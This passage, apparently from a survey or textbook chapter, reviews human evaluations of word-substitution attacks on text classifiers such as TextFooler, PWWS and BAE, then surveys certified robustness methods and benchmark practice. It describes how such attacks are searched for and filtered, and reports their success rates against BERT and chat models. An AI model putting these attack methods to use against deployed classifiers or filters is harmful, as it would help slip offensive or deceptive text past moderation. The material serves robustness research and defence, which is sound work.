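Every success rate in the previous section depends on a rule for deciding which rewordings count. Most word-replacement attacks apply this rule automatically and can let through sentences whose meaning has changed. Several groups of researchers have therefore asked people to read the altered texts. The readers rejected many of the texts, though the share varied greatly with the question they were asked.

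### Four constraints on a rewording

In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris and colleagues sorted the rules that an altered text might have to satisfy into four groups. They illustrated each group with a version of Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" that breaks the rules in that group.

| Constraint | What it requires | A change that breaks it |
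|---|---|---|
| Meaning | The altered text means the same as the original | "summer's" becomes "winter's" |
| Grammar | The change adds no grammatical errors | "compare" becomes "compares" |
| Overlap | Few characters differ from the original | Heavy misspelling of several words |
| Non-suspicion | A reader would not suspect that someone altered the text | "Shall I" becomes "Am I gonna" |

Not every attacker needs to meet all four constraints. Someone trying to get a plagiarised essay past a checker needs it to stay grammatical, but people who download a pirated document may know that the uploader altered it and not care, as long as it still says the same thing. The constraint on meaning is the only one that matters in nearly every case, because robustness tests rely on the right answer staying the same.

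### What judges made of two attacks

Morris and colleagues checked two attacks that claimed to satisfy these constraints, TextFooler and the genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues. They randomly sampled 100 successful examples for each pairing of attack and dataset, and ten crowdworkers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk judged each one. The workers saw the original and altered passages with the differences highlighted and rated how far they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). Morris and colleagues proposed an average of 4 ("agree") as the threshold.

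TextFooler's changes averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack's 2.70. Some of the changes are plainly wrong. In one review that BERT had rated positive, TextFooler changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". A classifier that rates the altered review as negative has made no obvious mistake.

The altered text also fell short on grammar and on passing as real. LanguageTool, an open-source grammar checker, found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's examples and 32% of the genetic attack's. Morris and colleagues then mixed TextFooler's short film reviews with real ones and asked workers which were computer-altered. The workers were right 69.2% of the time, against 50% for guessing, but they mistook 43% of the altered reviews for real ones.

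The wording of the question affects the ratings. Earlier studies had often asked how "similar" two texts were, and Morris and colleagues argue that people call two passages similar when they share nearly all their words, even if the few changed words reverse the sense. *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Hauser, Meng and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial run in which many workers agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserves the meaning of a sentence. The researchers had to add a note explaining that fitting the same context is not enough. Judges also disagree with one another. In Morris and colleagues' study, the most popular of the five answers drew only about five of the ten votes on average, so opinions were spread widely around the figure of 3.28.

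### Thresholds set from human ratings

TextFooler already had a filter for meaning, and Morris and colleagues asked how strict it would have to be for people to agree with it. They first showed workers pairs of words, asked whether replacing one with the other would generally preserve a sentence's meaning, and compared the answers with the cosine similarity of the words' embeddings. They chose a minimum similarity of 0.9, far higher than TextFooler's own. Jin and colleagues report TextFooler's minimum as 0.7, while Morris and Hauser, who both ran the attack from code, report it as 0.5.

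The researchers fixed the word rule at 0.9, generated altered texts at five levels of sentence similarity from 0.95 to 0.99, and collected ten ratings for each of 100 texts per level. On average, judges agreed that the texts kept their meaning at 0.98. TextFooler uses a different sentence encoder, so its threshold is not on the same scale. The researchers also used LanguageTool to reject any change that added an error.

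TFAdjusted searches in the same way as TextFooler and differs only in which altered texts it accepts. Average ratings for meaning rose to 4.06 on IMDB (long film reviews), 3.94 on Yelp (reviews of businesses) and 4.18 on MR (one-sentence film reviews). On MR, workers' accuracy at spotting altered texts fell to 58.8%. Attack success rates against BERT classifiers fell much further. The table gives these rates in percent, along with the results of an ablation in which the researchers removed one of the three rules at a time. SNLI and MNLI are tests of whether one sentence follows from another.

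| Dataset | TextFooler | TFAdjusted | Without the word rule | Without the sentence rule | Without the grammar rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 85.0 | 13.9 | 87.1 | 45.0 | 15.0 |
| Yelp | 93.2 | 5.3 | 74.6 | 22.9 | 5.8 |
| MR | 86.6 | 10.6 | 52.9 | 28.7 | 11.6 |
| SNLI | 94.5 | 7.2 | 69.8 | 31.2 | 9.0 |
| MNLI | 95.1 | 14.8 | 82.7 | 44.4 | 15.4 |

The word rule reduces the attack's success rate the most. Without it, success on MR returns to 52.9%, and success on IMDB returns to slightly above TextFooler's original level, even with the sentence rule still at 0.98. The sentence rule probably has little effect on IMDB because one bad word barely changes the numerical summary of a 200-word review. The grammar rule also has little effect, either because the other two rules already exclude most ungrammatical changes or because the checker misses them.

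On ten film reviews that the researchers picked at random, TextFooler succeeded on nine and TFAdjusted, which applies the filter, succeeded on one. TextFooler changed "hardly memorable" to "just memorable", which most readers would take as a different verdict. In its one success, TFAdjusted replaced "clever bits" with "clever traits", where TextFooler had used "clever smithereens".

### Looser rules behind a published lead

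Jin and colleagues reported higher success rates for TextFooler than Alzantot and colleagues did for the genetic attack. TextFooler may have searched better, but it also had more words to choose from, because it required a word similarity of only 0.5, against the genetic attack's 0.75. The comparison described earlier helps to separate these explanations because it ran both searches under TextFooler's constraints. Morris and colleagues also ran both under TFAdjusted's constraints.

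| Constraints | Search | Success rate (%) | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler's | TextFooler's | 91.1 | 77 |
| TextFooler's | Genetic | 95.0 | 3,226 |
| TFAdjusted's | TextFooler's | 10.6 | 27 |
| TFAdjusted's | Genetic | 12.0 | 4,432 |

The genetic search did better under both sets of rules, so TextFooler's published lead came from its looser constraints. TextFooler's real advantage is that it needs fewer queries. Under the stricter rules, the genetic search needed more than 160 times as many. The genetic search's lead is modest, and with 1,000 texts, the 1.4-point gap under the stricter rules could be chance. Changing the constraints moved the success rate by about 80 points, compared with at most four for changing the search.

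### One bad word in a changed text

Hauser and colleagues had workers rate individual substitutions. They attacked BERT on Yelp and on AG News, a set of news items sorted by topic, using TextFooler, BERT-Attack, BAE and PWWS, which takes its candidates from WordNet with no further check. For each attack, workers rated 100 word pairs without context on a scale from 1 to 7, and another 100 pairs inside an 11-word stretch of the text with the changed word highlighted.

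| Attack | Average rating, words alone | Average rating, in context | Rated 5 or higher in context (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.88 | 3.47 | 24 |
| PWWS | 3.83 | 2.70 | 13 |
| BERT-Attack | 2.27 | 2.55 | 7 |
| BAE | 1.64 | 1.85 | 3 |

A score of 5 means "somewhat agree". BAE requires a sentence similarity of 0.936, the highest of the four attacks, but received the worst ratings, so a high similarity score evidently does not guarantee that the text keeps its meaning. PWWS's rating drops by more than a point when workers see its words in context.

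Most attacks change several words, and Hauser and colleagues count an attack as valid only if every one of its substitutions is acceptable. If $p(i)$ is the share of successful attacks that change $i$ words, and $q$ is the share of single substitutions that people accept, then the share of valid attacks is roughly

$$p(\text{valid}) \approx \sum_i p(i)\, q^i.$$

With TextFooler's $q$ of 0.24, a text with one changed word has a 24% chance of being valid, a text with two has about 6%, and a text with three has just over 1%. Summed over the actual numbers of changed words, the estimated share of valid texts is about 4% for TextFooler, slightly less for PWWS, under 2% for BERT-Attack and about 1% for BAE. The paper's headline claim that 96% to 99% of successful attacks do not preserve meaning comes from these estimates.

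The formula treats substitutions as independent. Hauser and colleagues think it overestimates how many texts pass, because a reader who sees several changes is less likely to accept the whole text than the separate swaps would suggest. But it could also underestimate the number if acceptable swaps cluster in certain texts, such as those with many words that have close synonyms. Requiring every swap to be acceptable is also strict, since one doubtful swap in an 80-word review disqualifies the attack even if nobody would mistake the reviewer's opinion.

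### Why the candidate words go wrong

Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, looked for the cause of these poor ratings in how the attacks work. In "I highly recommend it", for example, "recommend" means to express a good opinion of something, and WordNet lists "commend" as a synonym for that sense. It lists "urge" and "advocate" for another sense, as when a travel agent recommends staying at home. PWWS pools WordNet's synonyms for every sense, so it may produce "I highly urge it".

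Chiang and Lee examined 4,140 successful PWWS attacks on a BERT classifier of news topics and used a program to identify the sense of each replaced word. Of 26,600 replacements, about 20% were synonyms for the sense the word had in the text, and 75% were synonyms for a different sense. Nearly 4% were other forms of the same word, such as a different tense. The high share of wrong-sense synonyms explains the drop that Hauser and colleagues saw when workers judged PWWS's words in context.

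Attacks that use embeddings or a masked language model have a different weakness. Chiang and Lee took words that TextFooler had replaced and generated 30 candidates for each by three common methods. They used WordNet to sort the candidates by kind. The table gives the average number of each kind among the 30.

| Source of candidates | Synonym, right sense | Synonym, wrong sense | Opposite | Other form of the word | None of these |
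|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings tuned for synonyms | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0 | 1.55 | 27.22 |
| BERT, with the word blanked out | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 28.93 |
| BERT, with the word left in | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 1.19 | 27.99 |

The two BERT rows support the earlier point that a word can fit a gap without sharing the original's meaning. The tuned embeddings avoid opposites but still return mostly words that are loosely related at best. The last column probably overstates the problem, because a word can be a decent substitute without appearing in WordNet's entry for the original. Chiang and Lee did not have people rate the many words counted in that column.

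Chiang and Lee tested whether the attacks' filters catch bad candidates. They measured how well a cut-off on word similarity separates right-sense synonyms from other kinds of word, on a scale where 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The cut-off scored 0.980 against opposites and about 0.9 against random words, but only 0.627 against wrong-sense synonyms and 0.433 against other forms of the same word. The last score is below chance because "recommends" tends to be rated more similar to "recommend" than a true synonym is. Raising the cut-off therefore removes real synonyms and keeps changes of tense and number.

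The sentence filter was even worse at detecting changes in meaning. Replacing up to ten words in a news item with random common words left its similarity to the original at roughly 0.80 or more, and attacks often use a threshold of around 0.85 or lower. Replacing words with their opposites lowered the score about as much as replacing them with synonyms.

LanguageTool also misses errors. Chiang and Lee took 1,039 sentences that it had passed as correct and introduced an average of 4.37 wrong verb forms per sentence, but it reported only 0.97 errors per sentence. Morris and colleagues reported no grammatical errors in TFAdjusted's examples, but this result is an artefact of using LanguageTool both to filter the examples and to count their errors. Chiang and Lee found that TFAdjusted's substitutions were often ungrammatical verb forms. Human ratings still indicate that its examples are better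 than TextFooler's.

### A similarity check that drifts

Hauser and colleagues report that TextFooler's sentence filter follows its published pseudocode and compares each candidate with the previous version of the text, which allows the drift described earlier. They changed the filter to compare every candidate with the original text, then raised the thresholds in stages. The table shows attack success rates, in percent, against undefended BERT classifiers.

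| Minimum word similarity | Minimum sentence similarity | Compared with | AG News | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.88 | Previous version | 85.0 | 90.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | Original | 25.0 | 49.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | Original | 22.5 | 42.6 |
| 0.7 | 0.90 | Original | 11.6 | 25.2 |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | Original | 7.5 | 11.1 |

Correcting the comparison alone, with both thresholds unchanged, cut the success rate by 60 points on news and 41 on reviews. An attack paper that reports its thresholds but not what they apply to omits a detail that can change the success rate more than most differences between attacks do.

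Hauser and colleagues prefer these intermediate thresholds to Morris and colleagues' 0.9 and 0.98, because a cut-off placed where people agree on average also discards the many substitutions below it that people accepted. Their argument is fair, and Chiang and Lee's finding about verb forms strengthens it, since a very high word threshold leaves the attack with a few real synonyms and inflections of the original word. The 5% to 15% success rates for TFAdjusted therefore come from one search that uses little compute and covers a narrow set of rewordings. They don't show how often a BERT classifier would fail on some acceptable rewording of its input, and that rate could well be higher.

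The title *BERT is Robust!* therefore claims too much. At the middle settings in the table, attacks still succeeded on a quarter of the Yelp reviews. The paper reports success rates below 5% for a defended model, which classifies eight randomly reworded copies of each text and combines the results. But the researchers tested that step with transferred attacks, using texts already found against the model without it. They acknowledge that an attack on the whole system might fare differently, and such an adaptive attack could succeed more often.

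### Readers who see only the altered text

A content moderator or the recipient of a phishing email sees the altered text and never the original. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) is the largest study of how such readers react. The researchers surveyed 378 adults on reviews from three datasets, using nine word-based attacks against DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT. Most of the earlier evaluations they reviewed had used fewer than ten judges. Each participant labelled five altered and five original texts as positive or negative and said whether each seemed written by a human or altered by a computer. At this stage, participants could not compare the two versions of a text.

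| Attack | Labelled correctly by readers (%) | Judged computer-altered (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BAE | 55.4 | 50.6 |
| CLARE | 55.4 | 55.9 |
| PSO | 63.5 | 68.5 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1 | 63.9 |
| PWWS | 74.8 | 65.5 |
| FGA | 84.2 | 46.5 |
| TextFooler | 85.9 | 61.5 |
| Kuleshov | 86.8 | 63.9 |
| IGA | 87.5 | 59.1 |
| All attacks | 71.9 | 60.3 |
| Original texts | 88.8 | 21.4 |

CLARE, like BAE, takes words from a masked language model, and FGA is a faster version of the genetic attack. With only two labels, 55% accuracy is close to guessing, so readers often agree with the classifier's "error" on BAE and CLARE texts. Dyrmishi and colleagues stress that readers put 28% of altered texts in a different class from the original. But readers also mislabelled 11% of the unaltered reviews, so the attacks account for about 17 of those 28 percentage points.

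Readers labelled TextFooler's altered texts correctly 85.9% of the time, which is not significantly below the rate for the originals. The estimate that only 4% of its attacks are valid comes from a stricter test. Hauser and colleagues required every substitution to preserve meaning, whereas Dyrmishi and colleagues required only that a reader could still tell praise from complaint, which can be possible even when a review contains several odd words. For example, TextFooler changed "Great character interaction" to "Gargantuan character interaction". The meaning has shifted and the phrase is peculiar, but many readers would probably still take it as praise, and a classifier that calls it negative has made a real mistake.

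Stricter rules cut TextFooler's success on MR from 86.6% to 10.6%, but only some of the lost 76 points were false successes. Some were texts like the "motorbike" review, where the classifier had good reason to change its answer. Others were clumsy texts that it should have got right. For a task with two broad labels, the number of false successes is probably closer to what Dyrmishi and colleagues' readers suggest than to Hauser and colleagues' estimate. The stricter standard is safer for question answering, where a single word can change the correct answer.

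The study used only reviews of at most 50 words. Heavily altered texts are also more common in its survey than in a typical attack, because the researchers sampled evenly across sizes of change, up to 40% of the words. They found no link between the size of the change and how accurately readers labelled the texts, although readers found larger changes more suspicious. Readers noticed added grammatical errors in 40.6% of altered texts, compared with 17.7% for LanguageTool.

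The measured rate of suspicion depends on how researchers ask the question and count the answers. In *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*, Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025) had workers rate film reviews from 1 (very confident that a human wrote it without alteration) to 5 (very confident that a computer altered it). Unaltered reviews averaged 2.05, TextFooler's 2.24 and BAE's 2.68. The difference between TextFooler's reviews and the unaltered ones was just short of statistical significance. If only scores of 4 and 5 count as suspicion, workers suspected 27% of the altered texts and 17% of the originals. If every score above 1 counts, they suspected 71% and 61%. The gap is ten points either way, compared with 39 in Dyrmishi and colleagues' survey, which asked a yes-or-no question. The two studies also differ on whether BAE or TextFooler looks more suspicious, and Tonni and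 colleagues say they are unsure why. Their target classifier was again a BERT model.

### Whether an attacker needs to pass as natural

One reply to these studies is that an attack can do harm without looking natural. Tonni and colleagues cite a 2022 argument by Chen and colleagues to this effect, with the example of someone trying to get offensive language past a web filter. The sender succeeds if the filter misses the message and it still offends the reader, even if the wording is strange. Phishing is different, because a recipient who notices odd phrasing may delete the email. Dyrmishi and colleagues accept that the right test depends on the attacker's aim, and ask researchers to state which systems they have in mind.

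The reply holds for attacks that are ungrammatical or easy to spot, but not for those that lose the original message. *The Limits of Adversarial Text Attacks*, a post on Dyrmishi's website, gives the example of a hateful message in which "hate" becomes "love". The message gets through the filter, but the sender has achieved nothing. The toned-down hate speech in Sultana and colleagues' experiments, described in the previous section, is a milder case. Naturalness still matters if a test is supposed to represent ordinary users, because few people would describe a film as "a grates, lanky flick", another TextFooler output.

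A second objection is that nearly all of these human studies used classifiers built on BERT or its relatives, from 2018 and 2019, so their success rates are weak evidence about the chat models of 2026. The findings about filters apply better to newer models because they concern the texts and the measuring tools. A sentence encoder that barely distinguishes a synonym from an opposite has the same fault whichever model is attacked.

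### Rewordings written by language models

Paraphrases by current language models rarely contain the clumsy substitutions that made TextFooler's changes easy to spot, but they can still change what a question means. *InfiniteScienceGym* (2026), a benchmark of questions about scientific data, uses language models to turn stiff template questions into ones a scientist might ask. Its developers inspected 50 paraphrases from each of three models by hand.

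| Model that wrote the paraphrases | Same meaning (%) | Unambiguous (%) | Fluent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 96 | 98 | 100 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 68 | 96 |
| Qwen3 4B | 78 | 80 | 94 |

Nearly every paraphrase from the three models, all released in 2025, was fluent, so a reader who sees only the new version usually can't tell that its meaning has changed. Gemma, the largest model, did worst at preserving meaning, although with 50 paraphrases per model, part of its gap to Qwen3 could be chance. The choice of paraphrasing model therefore limits what a drop in scores can show. If 38% of reworded questions no longer match their originals, those questions alone could in principle account for a drop of up to 38 percentage points, compared with four for GPT-OSS. The benchmark's developers advise caution about results that rely on the Gemma and Qwen paraphrases.

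Hand-checking is slow, so many recent studies use another language model instead. *Brittlebench* (2026), which measures how far rewording shifts scores on six benchmarks, compared one such judge, GPT-4o, with people. Three expert annotators rated 35 pairs for each combination of benchmark and type of change, with deliberately faulty paraphrases mixed in. They agreed with GPT-4o in 94% of cases. Raw agreement can overstate a judge's reliability, because a judge that approves everything will agree with people most of the time if most paraphrases are sound. Weighted kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.678 on five-point ratings. This is good agreement but leaves room for error on the borderline cases.

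*SPARTA* (2025), which describes an attack on image models that mark out objects from a written request, reports that language-model judges often approved paraphrases so long or abstract that they read like riddles. The researchers rewrote the judge's instructions, accepted only paraphrases with the top score of 5, and filtered out those too distant in meaning. They then tested these changes with human studies. SECA's checker, covered in the previous section, was similarly lenient.

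Other recent papers report checks done only by a model. *AgentRobustBench* (2026), a test of models that call software tools, had GPT-5.4 score 196 altered texts for equivalence. The developers give rewriting "standard deviation" as "variance measure" as an example of a change that can shift the meaning of a tool's description. Variance is the square of the standard deviation. Yet none of the rewritten descriptions that GPT-5.4 scored received a 2 or below, the range for a change of intent. *Hallucination-R1* (September 2026) counts a wrong answer as a failure only if an automatic check has called the paraphrase equivalent to the original. That rule is better than none, but any faulty paraphrase the check approves can still add a false failure to the total.

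Checking a random sample of paraphrases can also underestimate how often a search attack succeeds with a flawed one. Suppose 4% of a model's paraphrases change the question, as with GPT-OSS above, and a search tries 30 of them for each question. If the errors fall at random, there is a 71% chance that at least one of the 30 is faulty, and the search may well favour that one. To measure how often this happens, people would need to read the rewordings that the search reports as successes.

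## Mathematical guarantees against word substitution

Even if people had approved every replacement word that an attack may use, a search that found no failure would not prove the model robust, because it tries only a tiny share of the possible versions. A sentence with eight replaceable words and five synonyms for each has six options per position, counting the original word, which gives $6^8 = 1{,}679{,}616$ versions. TextFooler's average of 166 queries on short film reviews would cover about one in 10,000 of them.

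Word substitution can produce too many versions of a real text to check one by one. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) allowed up to eight replacements per word in IMDB film reviews. The median review had $10^{31}$ versions and the maximum was $10^{271}$. At a billion versions a second, checking $10^{31}$ would take more than 300 trillion years. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) shows that, in general, a checker that sees only a model's answers must in the worst case test about as many inputs as exist, because any input it skips could be the one that fails.

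A *certificate* is a proof that no rewording from a stated set can change the model's answer. *Certified accuracy* is the share of inputs that the model gets right and for which the proof succeeds. It bounds the worst-case accuracy from below, as accuracy under attack bounds it from above:

$$A_{cert} \le A_{worst} \le A_{attack}.$$

Certified accuracy is pessimistic because a proof can fail even when the model handles every version correctly.

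### Interval bounds

Jia and colleagues replace each number in a word's embedding with a range that covers every allowed synonym, then calculate what the network could output from those ranges. As an invented example, suppose each word has two numbers, and a review counts as positive if the first minus the second is above zero.

| Word | First number | Second number | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| perfect | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
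| flawless | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| spotless | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

The first number ranges from 0.5 to 0.9 and the second from 0.1 to 0.6. The lowest score these ranges allow is 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1. Because this is below zero, the proof fails, even though all three words give a positive score. No word on the list has both 0.5 as its first number and 0.6 as its second.

In a full network, the calculation starts with the ranges for every word in the text and uses each layer's ranges to compute those of the next. For a weighted sum, the highest output comes from the highest values of the inputs with positive weights and the lowest values of the inputs with negative weights. One pass through the network covers every combination of replacements. The text is certified if the correct label has the highest score even in the worst case the final ranges allow.

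With ordinary networks, the ranges usually become too wide to prove anything. Jia and colleagues therefore trained their networks to minimise a mix of the usual error and the worst error that the ranges allow. The table shows results for a convolutional network on 1,000 IMDB reviews and, on SNLI, for a simpler model that adds up word embeddings. The attack was a genetic search.

| Task and training | Accuracy under attack (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
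|---|---|---|
| IMDB, ordinary training | 7.9 | 0.1 |
| IMDB, with randomly reworded examples added | 35.2 | 0.3 |
| IMDB, trained for certificates | 75.0 | 74.2 |
| SNLI, ordinary training | 40.5 | 2.3 |
| SNLI, with randomly reworded examples added | 68.5 | 7.7 |
| SNLI, trained for certificates | 75.0 | 72.7 |

The worst-case accuracy of the certified IMDB model must lie between 74.2% and 75.0%. For the model trained on reworded examples, it could be from 0.3% to 35.2%, and the figures don't show whether that gap comes from a weak attack or a loose proof. Certifying the 1,000 reviews took five seconds, while the genetic attack took over three hours. Certified training lowered ordinary accuracy from 89% to 81% on IMDB and from 83% to 79% on SNLI.

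Interval bounds don't scale well because the ranges widen exponentially with the number of layers. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports no usable result for BERT for this reason. Larger models need a method that doesn't follow the calculation through the network.

### Voting over random substitutions

*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) applies randomised smoothing to synonym substitution. The system makes many randomly reworded copies of a text, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. The resulting guarantee applies to this voting system, not to the underlying classifier on its own.

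Each word has a pool of up to 100 similar words, and each copy of the sentence contains one word drawn at random from each pool. If an attacker replaces a word with a listed synonym, the synonym's pool overlaps with the original word's pool, so many of the same copies can arise from either sentence. The classifier gives identical copies the same label, so only copies outside the overlap can change the vote.

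Let $o_i$ be the smallest share of its pool that word $i$ has in common with any of its listed synonyms. If the attacker may replace all $L$ words, the vote share of any label can move by at most

$$D = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{L} o_i.$$

The attacker can lower the leading label's share by up to $D$ and raise the runner-up's by up to $D$. The text is therefore certified if the leading label is correct and its lead exceeds $2D$. With eight words and an overlap of 0.98 each, $D$ is about 0.15, so a lead of more than 30 percentage points is enough. With an overlap of 0.90, $D$ is about 0.57, and even a unanimous vote is not enough.

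Ye and colleagues build the pools by following links from synonym to synonym. If a linked group has fewer than 100 words, all its members share the same pool, so their overlap is 1 and replacing one with another cannot affect the vote. If every word had an imperfect overlap, guarantees for long texts would be practically impossible.

The system estimates the vote shares from 5,000 random copies of each text. With two labels, the measured lead must exceed $2D$ by about 4.6 percentage points to allow for sampling error at 99% confidence.

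On IMDB, an undefended BERT classifier was 91% accurate on the original reviews and 20.1% accurate under TextFooler. The voting version had a certified accuracy of 87.35%, and Ye and colleagues conclude that its accuracy under TextFooler must be at least that high. This follows only if TextFooler takes its replacements from the certified list, which requires a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. TextFooler's usual cut-off is lower. On Amazon product reviews, which have five labels, certified accuracy was only 24.92%, compared with 14.00% for interval bounds.

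The size of the pools also matters. These are the results for a convolutional network on IMDB:

| Maximum words per pool | Accuracy on original text (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.5 | 65.6 |
| 100 | 88.1 | 81.2 |
| 1,000 | 67.5 | 65.1 |

Small pools overlap too little for the proof to succeed often. Very large pools fill the copies with unrelated words, which the classifier handles badly even without an attack.

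### Insertions, deletions and changes of order

*Text-CRS* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2023) extended randomised smoothing to other edits of single words. For synonyms, the random copies use the closest ones most often. For reordering, the method shuffles words within groups, and for deletions it drops words at random. For insertions, it shuffles the whole text and adds random noise to the word vectors.

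With BERT on IMDB, the best certified accuracies were 89.6% for synonyms, 92.4% for reordering, 90.8% for insertion and 91.4% for deletion. Ordinary accuracy without the defence was 91.5%. The certified figures appear to count a text as certified even if the certificate covers only a very small change. Certified accuracy falls as the required change grows, and beyond a certain size it is zero. Zhang and colleagues also measured a certified accuracy of 84.4% on IMDB texts that TextFooler had used to fool the undefended classifier. The undefended classifier scores 0% on these texts because the researchers kept only the successful attacks.

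The guarantee for insertions is stated in distances between word vectors, which don't correspond closely to sets of words. For BERT, a certified distance of 2 covers about 53% of random insertions from a word's five nearest neighbours, but only 11% of those from its 50 nearest. Estimating the votes at 99.9% confidence also took 100,000 copies of each text.

Certified accuracies from different papers are not comparable. Jia and colleagues' method scored 74.2% on IMDB in their own paper and 79.74% in Ye and colleagues' tests, which used a different synonym list and sample of reviews. The 2022 causal intervention method scored 76.45% on IMDB in its original paper and between 82.4% and 84.8% in Zhang and colleagues' tests.

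### The list behind the proof

A certificate covers only the rewordings on its list, and a list can include too much or too little. Jia and colleagues considered making a model robust by design by having it treat all linked neighbours as the same word. Following the links put 19,122 of 50,000 words into one group, which included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". If a list allows "good" to become "bad", a certificate for a review that depends on that word proves that the classifier will misread the altered review. Chiang and Lee found that lists built from word vectors contain mostly words that are not synonyms.

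The lists also have large gaps. Of the 50,000 words, 24,389 had no neighbours, so a certificate doesn't cover any replacement for nearly half of the vocabulary. The guarantee also doesn't cover attacks that use a good synonym missing from the list.

Whole-sentence paraphrase is harder still, because there is no agreed list of all the ways to rewrite a sentence. Zhang and colleagues leave it out, noting that rephrasing makes it difficult to preserve the meaning. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) uses two declared, finite lists, one of variants that keep the meaning and one of variants that change it. Its certificate proves that a text encoder places every variant on the first list closer to the original than any on the second. That is useful for document search, but the guarantee does not cover unlisted paraphrases.

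Another option is to count every text within a set distance of the original, as measured by an encoder, as an allowed rewording. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, points out that this distance, and therefore the robustness estimate, depends on the choice of encoder. Two researchers using different encoders could test the same model with the same distance limit and certify different sets of texts.

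### Certificates for large language models

Randomised smoothing needs only a model's answers, so it can in principle work with commercial chat models. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) applied it to GPT-3.5, a 2022 model that was several generations old when the paper appeared. The system uses a language model to rank the words in a text by importance and keeps a fixed number of them. It then makes 1,000 copies of the text, replacing a random share of the remaining words with similar ones. Finally, it groups the copies by meaning and counts the model's answers to the largest group.

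A *certified radius* is the number of words an attacker can change without changing the answer. Suppose a model's answer is decided by a vote over many copies of a ten-word text, each keeping three words chosen at random. Changing one word affects the 30% of copies that keep it. Each of those copies could switch its vote from the leading answer to the runner-up, so the leading answer needs a lead of more than 60 points to be guaranteed. Changing two words affects 53% of copies, and no lead is large enough.

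| Task | Average certified radius, in words | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment of film reviews) | 1.58 | 1.38 |
| AG News (news topics) | 3.51 | 3.08 |
| GSM8K (school maths problems) | 1.16 | 0.92 |

The confidence level is 95%. Wang and colleagues tested 2,000 examples from each dataset, which means up to two million model calls per dataset. Their system made the copies about 6.8 times faster than the earlier method.

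Several features weaken the guarantee. It covers the trimmed text, but an attacker edits the full text and might change which words survive the trimming. The formula also multiplies the attacker's effect by a "stability factor" between 0 and 1, and setting it below 1 means assuming that the model's answers change less than they could in the worst case. Finally, the proof assumes that the replacement words depend only on the words each copy keeps. The system appears to choose synonyms of the word it is replacing, so changing that word would also change the replacements, which the proof doesn't seem to allow for.

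The formal guarantee applies to any changed word, whether or not it is a synonym. In a maths problem, changing one number usually changes the right answer, which makes a model's unchanged answer wrong, so a larger radius is not clearly better on such a task.

Small radii also let attackers change more words than the guarantee covers. When Wang and colleagues ran TextBugger against the same defence on Vicuna, an open chat model, the attack succeeded on 41.3% of the SST-2 reviews that the model had classified correctly, cutting accuracy from 91% to about 53%.

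*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies interval bounds to open-weight language models. The method runs a fixed set of paraphrases through a model, records the internal values for one chosen word, and finds the smallest box containing them. It then proves a bound for everything inside the box, one block of layers at a time. The median time was about 1.4 minutes per sentence for each block, or roughly 45 minutes per sentence for a 32-block model. A bound on one block does not guarantee that the model's final answer stays the same.

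### A bound from random rewordings

Testers who can't obtain a certificate can still draw a precise conclusion from random testing. Suppose a generator produces rewordings of a question at random, and the model fails on a share $p$ of everything it could produce. The chance that $n$ independent rewordings all pass is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for $p$ gives the highest failure rate that is consistent with a clean run at 95% confidence:

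$$p_{max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

| Rewordings tested, with no failure | Upper bound on the failure rate (%) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45.1 |
| 10 | 25.9 |
| 100 | 2.95 |
| 1,000 | 0.30 |

Benchmark studies often test five rewordings of a question, but a model that passes all five could still fail almost half the time on that question. If the model fails on some rewordings, a Clopper–Pearson interval gives the corresponding bound on its failure rate. Wang and colleagues use the same kind of interval for their vote shares.

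The bound concerns the average case. If the generator picks evenly among the 1,679,616 versions of the eight-word example, a failure rate of 2.95% means the model gets nearly 50,000 of them wrong. A model could pass 100 random tests and still leave that many failures for an attacker to find. Randomised smoothing also relies on random samples, but the calculation about overlapping pools extends its result to every listed rewording, a step that plain random testing lacks. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) derives certificates that are also average-case guarantees, since they hold with a certain probability over random changes to the input.

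The bound also applies only to rewordings from the generator that was sampled. If a language model wrote all the samples in standard English, the result doesn't extend to users who write in dialect. The samples must also be independent. A model asked for 100 different paraphrases in a single request tends to avoid repeating itself, so the formula doesn't strictly apply to its list.

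## Fixed collections of adversarial inputs: AdvGLUE and PromptRobust

Search attacks, certificates and random tests all have to start again for each new model. With a fixed collection, researchers generate and check the altered inputs once, then give the same inputs to every later model. The main benefit is fewer calls to the model. *PromptRobust* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports that finding one damaging version of an instruction took about 100 passes through the test questions on average. With 200 questions, that is 20,000 calls, while testing a finished version takes 200. The reduction also makes it practical to have people check the inputs.

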